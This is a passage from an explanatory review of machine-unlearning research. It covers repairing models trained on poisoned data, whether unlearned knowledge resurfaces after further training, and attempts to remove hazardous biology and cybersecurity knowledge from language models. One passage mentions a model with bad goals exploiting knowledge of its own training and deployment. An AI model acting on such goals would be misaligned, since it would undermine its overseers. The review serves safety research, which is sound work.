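- Removing poisoned examples requires a larger change in the parameters than removing random clean ones, so a method with a small budget may stop too early.
- The required change is almost at right angles to the updates that clean data produces. Further training on clean data therefore does little to correct the problem, and a method may need to use the poisons themselves.

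If the second explanation holds for deep networks, it is unclear why fine-tuning did so well for Li and colleagues. The amount of training may account for part of the difference. Goel and colleagues tested the same kind of fine-tuning in 2024, which they called catastrophic forgetting. On CIFAR-10, they ran it for 1,000 steps after 4,000 steps of original training, which is a quarter of the original training, compared with at most a tenth for Pawelczyk and colleagues. Settling this would require testing fine-tuning with the same attack, network and amount of training. Until then, retraining is the safer choice for anyone who has enough compute.

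### Does a fine-tuned model match a retrained one?

Even if fine-tuning stops an attack, the resulting model may differ from a retrained one in ways that appear only later. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) split a network into a body, which turns each input x into a list of features, φ(x), and a head, which combines those features into an output. Two models can have different features and still give the same outputs if their heads compensate for the difference.

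Further training can undo this agreement. Suppose a developer takes one gradient step on the heads of both models, using an example x_i. The step size is η, and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, which is the same for both models because their outputs are the same. The new difference between their outputs on another example x_j is

−η g_i [φ_retr(x_i)·φ_retr(x_j) − φ_unl(x_i)·φ_unl(x_j)],

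where "retr" is the retrained model and "unl" the unlearned one. Each dot product measures how similar the model's features are for the two examples. If the retrained model gives them a similarity of 0.9 and the unlearned model 0.1, then with η = 0.1 and a gradient of size 0.5, their outputs differ by 0.04 after one step. The two models stay in agreement after a step on any of the examples only if they assign the same similarity to every pair.

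To test whether such differences matter in practice, Dolgova and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, then removed 20 of its 100 classes. After unlearning, they froze the model's body and trained a new head to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. The table compares retraining with three of their eight unlearning methods. The CIFAR-100 test images include the removed classes, so a model that has forgotten them should score lower than the original.

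| Method | Accuracy on removed training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 test images | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0% | 70.8% | 90.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3% | 65.0% | 79.6% |
| Representation Unlearning | 2.8% | 70.6% | 85.6% |
| Influence Unlearning | 100.0% | 86.7% | 89.7% |

Fine-tuning was nearly 11 points behind retraining on the flowers. This defect was already partly visible on the CIFAR-100 test images, where fine-tuning was almost six points behind. Representation Unlearning is a better example of what ordinary tests can miss, because it nearly matched retraining on CIFAR-100 but still lost almost five points on the flowers.

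Influence Unlearning uses influence functions to calculate a change to the parameters directly. It kept good features for flowers, but the model could still recognise every removed training image. Delta-Influence only needs influence functions to separate poisoned examples from clean ones, which may be why it succeeds despite their known inaccuracy.

The fine-tuning in this experiment is the same basic procedure as Goel and colleagues' catastrophic forgetting. Dolgova and colleagues ran it for 5 passes through the data, again a tenth of the 50 passes in the original training, so a longer run might have come closer to retraining.

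A more important difference is that they deleted ordinary data. Removing a fifth of the classes takes away many useful features, whereas removing poisons should leave the model's legitimate tasks unchanged. Their closest experiment to a poisoning case removed 4.64% of the CIFAR-100 training images, specifically sea animals on blue backgrounds and plants on green ones, so that the deleted images shared a simple visual shortcut. Again, methods could do well on standard tests while producing models whose features differed substantially from those of a retrained model.

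Dolgova and colleagues also prove, for a small artificial model, that deleting a tiny share of the data and retraining can produce a model with a feature the original never had. When they instead combined fine-tuning with training on random labels for the deleted examples, the model still relied mainly on its old shortcut. With 1% of the data deleted, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong as the new feature, whereas in the retrained model the shortcut's relative strength shrinks towards zero. If poisoned data had likewise kept a network from learning a useful feature, fine-tuning could stop the attack but leave the developer with a worse starting point for later training than retraining would.

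## Can unlearning guarantee that a dangerous capability is gone?

Repairing a poisoned model means undoing the effect of particular training examples. Making a model unable to help with a biological weapon is harder, because the model could acquire that ability from many sources. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning cannot completely solve this problem. Later experiments support this for the 2024 methods, which mostly hid knowledge that further training could bring back. Newer methods resist such recovery much better, but none comes with a guarantee, and some obstacles would remain even with a perfect method.

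### Four possible uses

In their introduction, Barez and colleagues consider four uses of unlearning:

- Managing hazardous knowledge. Removal has a limited effect, because a model may reconstruct what it lost from harmless knowledge that it kept.
- Mitigating jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. Unlearning can remove specific weaknesses that came from the training data, but other bypasses exploit functions that the model needs.
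- Correcting a model's values. Targeted removal is unreliable, because values emerge from the model's knowledge and abilities as a whole.
- Privacy and legal compliance. They call this the most viable use, because the developer removes specific, identifiable data.

When discussing jailbreaks, they cite *Corrective Machine Unlearning* as evidence that unlearning can help with poisoned data. That is a generous reading, since most methods in that paper failed when developers had found only some of the poisoned data.

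They are more hopeful in their survey of applications, one of the two sections to which Prabhu contributed substantially. They suggest that developers could remove a model's knowledge of its own training and deployment, so that a model with bad goals could not exploit that knowledge. This is compatible with their conclusion about values, because it would leave the model's goals unchanged and only limit what it could do.

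### Two methods for language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and training raises the probability of the continuations in its training data. Gradient ascent does the reverse for the forget set. If p(y | x) is the probability of continuation y after text x, the method maximises

L = −E[log p(y | x)],

where E is the average over the forget set. L has no upper limit. Reducing a probability from 1% to 0.01% adds about 4.6 to L, and reducing it from 0.01% to 0.0001% adds the same again, so the method can keep changing a model that has long stopped producing the text. Barez and colleagues report that it also disrupts unrelated knowledge and can make the whole model collapse. Researchers often add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other text, or alter only the most relevant parameters.

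Representation misdirection changes the model's internal activity. Let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer, h₀(x) the original model's activations there, and r a fixed random vector. The method minimises

E_forget ‖h(x) − r‖² + w E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

The first term replaces the model's activity on hazardous text with noise, and the second, weighted by w, preserves its activity on other text. Shashwat Goel co-wrote the 2024 paper that introduced the best-known version, RMU, along with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

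RMU preserves general performance well, but Barez and colleagues report that it does not withstand fine-tuning by an attacker. They also cite evidence that much of its effect comes from noise that the model injects when it detects a hazardous topic. If so, the model may still have the knowledge.

### Rebuilding a capability from harmless knowledge

A capability usually combines many pieces of knowledge, so a model that has unlearned documents on security exploits might still work out an exploit from basic programming concepts. This first step in the case against a guarantee rests on reasoning, because Barez and colleagues cite no experiment in which a model worked out an exploit this way after unlearning.

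The argument is plausible, but it applies equally to a model that never saw the hazardous documents, since that model would have the same harmless knowledge. This problem therefore limits every attempt to control a model through its training data, including retraining from scratch, and it should matter more as models get better at reasoning.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition that helps to show where the limit lies. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained parameters and U the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer if

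I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. They apply this only to answers that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning could in principle remove such a fact completely. It cannot stop a model from working out something that follows from the knowledge it keeps.

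Triantafillou and colleagues leave general capabilities out of their definition of unlearning because it is hard even to define success for them. They add that researchers working on large language models often do not know which examples produced a behaviour, and may use a forget set that was never in the training data.

Barez and colleagues also suggest that a model that loses hazardous chemical or biological knowledge may develop new, harder-to-detect ways to reach the same result. They cite no experiment for this, yet they treat it as a sign that knowledge is more entangled than researchers had thought. The hypothesis is worth testing, but without evidence it adds little to the argument.

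### Knowledge that defenders need

Security professionals need detailed information about vulnerabilities to fix them. A model that lacks this information may also fail to detect the same vulnerabilities in new code. Removing dual-use knowledge can therefore hinder legitimate work and weaken the model's own safeguards. Barez and colleagues support this mainly by argument.

Later experiments give it partial support. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) discusses two studies in which researchers filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of training data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this happens with general tendencies, such as producing toxic language, but not with precise scientific knowledge. Their own biology results fit that explanation but do not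 prove it.

A company that controls access to its model could also keep hazardous knowledge out of the parameters and supply it to trusted users from a separate database. That would reduce the conflict between security professionals and everyone else. This approach would not work for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the company could not control who connected it to such a database.

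### Why passing a test is not enough

After unlearning, a developer can test the model by trying various ways of getting it to answer questions about the removed subject. If every attempt fails, another might still succeed, so testing cannot, even in principle, guarantee that the capability is gone. Barez and colleagues also cite experiments in which supposedly removed knowledge resurfaced.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that a model's outputs can be misleading about whether a capability is gone. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages, until their outputs almost matched. When they next trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same pattern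 when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

Before the further training, both models would have scored nearly the same on a test of their outputs. They could be distinguished under the formal retraining standard, which is based on comparing parameters, but developers of large models can usually check only behaviour.

Tests can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's four-option biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%.

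### The evidence on relearning

Barez and colleagues claim that removed knowledge returns after a little further training, and this claim has the strongest experimental support. The experiments need careful design, because training a model on a fact will teach it that fact even if unlearning had removed it.

Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by dividing facts into groups that shared almost no information. They unlearned all the groups, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on another. They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, to the language model Llama 3 8B. For facts from the model's original training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

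That figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions, 88% of that score would be about 62%, or 81% of the original margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Even so, the methods had clearly hidden most of the facts without removing them.

Two of the methods did much better, with recovery below 35%, on invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model in a later round of training. Tests that teach a model new facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is. Deeb and Roger also say that their test does not cover capabilities such as coding, because it is hard to find groups of coding questions that share little information.

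In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) ask whether further training restores the lost knowledge and whether unlearning damages other knowledge. They worked mainly with Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, and had it unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code through a long series of deletion requests. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

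| Unlearning method | Data used for relearning | Forget set, after unlearning | Forget set, after relearning | Retain set, after unlearning | Retain set, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, small updates | Forget set | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, large updates | Forget set | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Selective method, smaller updates | Half the retain set | 37.8% | 46.9% | 55.9% | 58.3% |
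| Selective method, larger updates | Unrelated text | 27.8% | 31.5% | 51.4% | 53.5% |

Gradient ascent with small updates seemed to erase almost everything it targeted, but relearning restored it. Large updates erased it permanently but also did permanent damage to the rest of the model. The selective method, which changes only the most influential parameters, came closest to permanent removal without that damage.

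Xu and colleagues call this last result "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is necessary because they did not try relearning from the forget set in those two runs. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The selective method also substantially reduced accuracy on the retain set, by about 10 and 14 points.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) finds the same weakness in representation misdirection (RMU). After modest further training, RMU models regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP questions. Some other models regained little, but only because their general abilities had collapsed. A claim that a model resists relearning therefore means little without evidence that the model kept its general abilities.

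*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that training on a small number of related examples fully restored the unlearned knowledge. Training on biology even restored knowledge of cybersecurity, which suggests that the method had hidden both subjects in a similar way. Unrelated examples did not restore the knowledge, although Barez and colleagues, citing two earlier papers, had warned that a little harmless, unrelated data could be enough. Whether unrelated data can restore knowledge therefore seems to depend on the method and the setting.

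*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports a more hopeful result with a method that acts while the model is running. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions stayed at or below 0.25% after continued training, with little loss of general knowledge. The method may suit a company that runs its own model, but someone who downloads an open-weight model could presumably run it without the added protection.

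### Approaches that resist relearning

Relearning is mostly a fault of particular unlearning methods. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers unlearn some of their training examples, which reduced accuracy on those examples to around 50%. Further training on only the rest of the training data raised it to nearly 100%. A model retrained from scratch without the unlearned examples stayed at 50%.

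Siddiqui and colleagues found that they could partly predict a model's resistance to relearning from how far unlearning had moved its parameters from their original values. They used this finding to design methods that resist relearning better than earlier ones. Methods that make only small changes to a model may leave most of the old knowledge in place.

Lee and colleagues go further and replace the parameters. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the result. This is called distillation. The new network learns the behaviour that the old one displays, but mostly does not inherit the abilities that it hides. To save computation, they also tried starting from a partly scrambled copy of the unlearned model:

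θ_start = (1 − m) θ_unlearned + m s N.

N is a set of random numbers, s sets their scale, and m runs from 0 to 1. A higher m destroys more of the old model. This slows relearning, but repairing the damage takes more training. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much computation.

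That result comes from the small language and arithmetic experiments. In a more realistic test on WMDP, using the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, the method again slowed relearning. But it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance between performance and resistance to relearning. Lee and colleagues suspect that they used too little data for distillation, only 0.015% as much as in the original training set.

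The most direct alternative is to filter out hazardous text before training. O'Brien and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote *Open Problems*, did this for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which cut about 8% of the main training data. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, passed such documents to a classifier that could approve harmless ones.

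The filtered models performed about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text related to the removed material. That is more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid those methods but had no effect on the filtered models.

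Filtering did not help when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, because the models could use it. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much for a determined attacker, although suitable data may be expensive to collect. They tested factual knowledge in fairly weak models, so the results do not show whether a much stronger model could reconstruct the missing knowledge by reasoning.

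### Do safety measures interfere with one another?

Barez and colleagues warn that combining safety techniques can add to the loss of performance. This has some support from Xu and colleagues, who nearly destroyed a model by using gradient ascent for a long series of deletions. Barez and colleagues also warn that repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining may make a model resist later changes, but they offer no experiment to support this.

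O'Brien and colleagues found that combining safeguards can help or hurt. They added circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, to their filtered models. This stopped the models from using hazardous information in the prompt, but no combination withstood an attack that also used fine-tuning. In another experiment, they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, and the models' scores on the hazardous questions often rose. They suspect the false documents helped the models exploit weaknesses in the test. Developers therefore need to test for interference, but the risk does not rule out combining safeguards.

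### Is privacy the easier case?

Privacy is easier in one important respect, because the developer knows which records to remove and can define success. But Barez and colleagues, whose study does not focus on privacy, acknowledge that the law treats deletion as all or nothing while current checks give only probabilistic assurance. *From Dormant to Deleted* shows that deleted examples can also come back in image classifiers. Deletion may also create a new leak, since *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reports that changes in a model's behaviour can reveal what someone asked it to forget.

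A guarantee is possible if the developer plans for it before training. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model trained this way meets the retraining standard for one deleted record without any unlearning. The guarantee weakens as deletions accumulate. In the simplest case, with δ = 0, deleting k records replaces ε with kε. If ε is 0.1, ten deletions could change the probability of any group of models by up to a factor of about 2.7. After a thousand deletions, the bound is too loose to be useful, and the developer would need to retrain.
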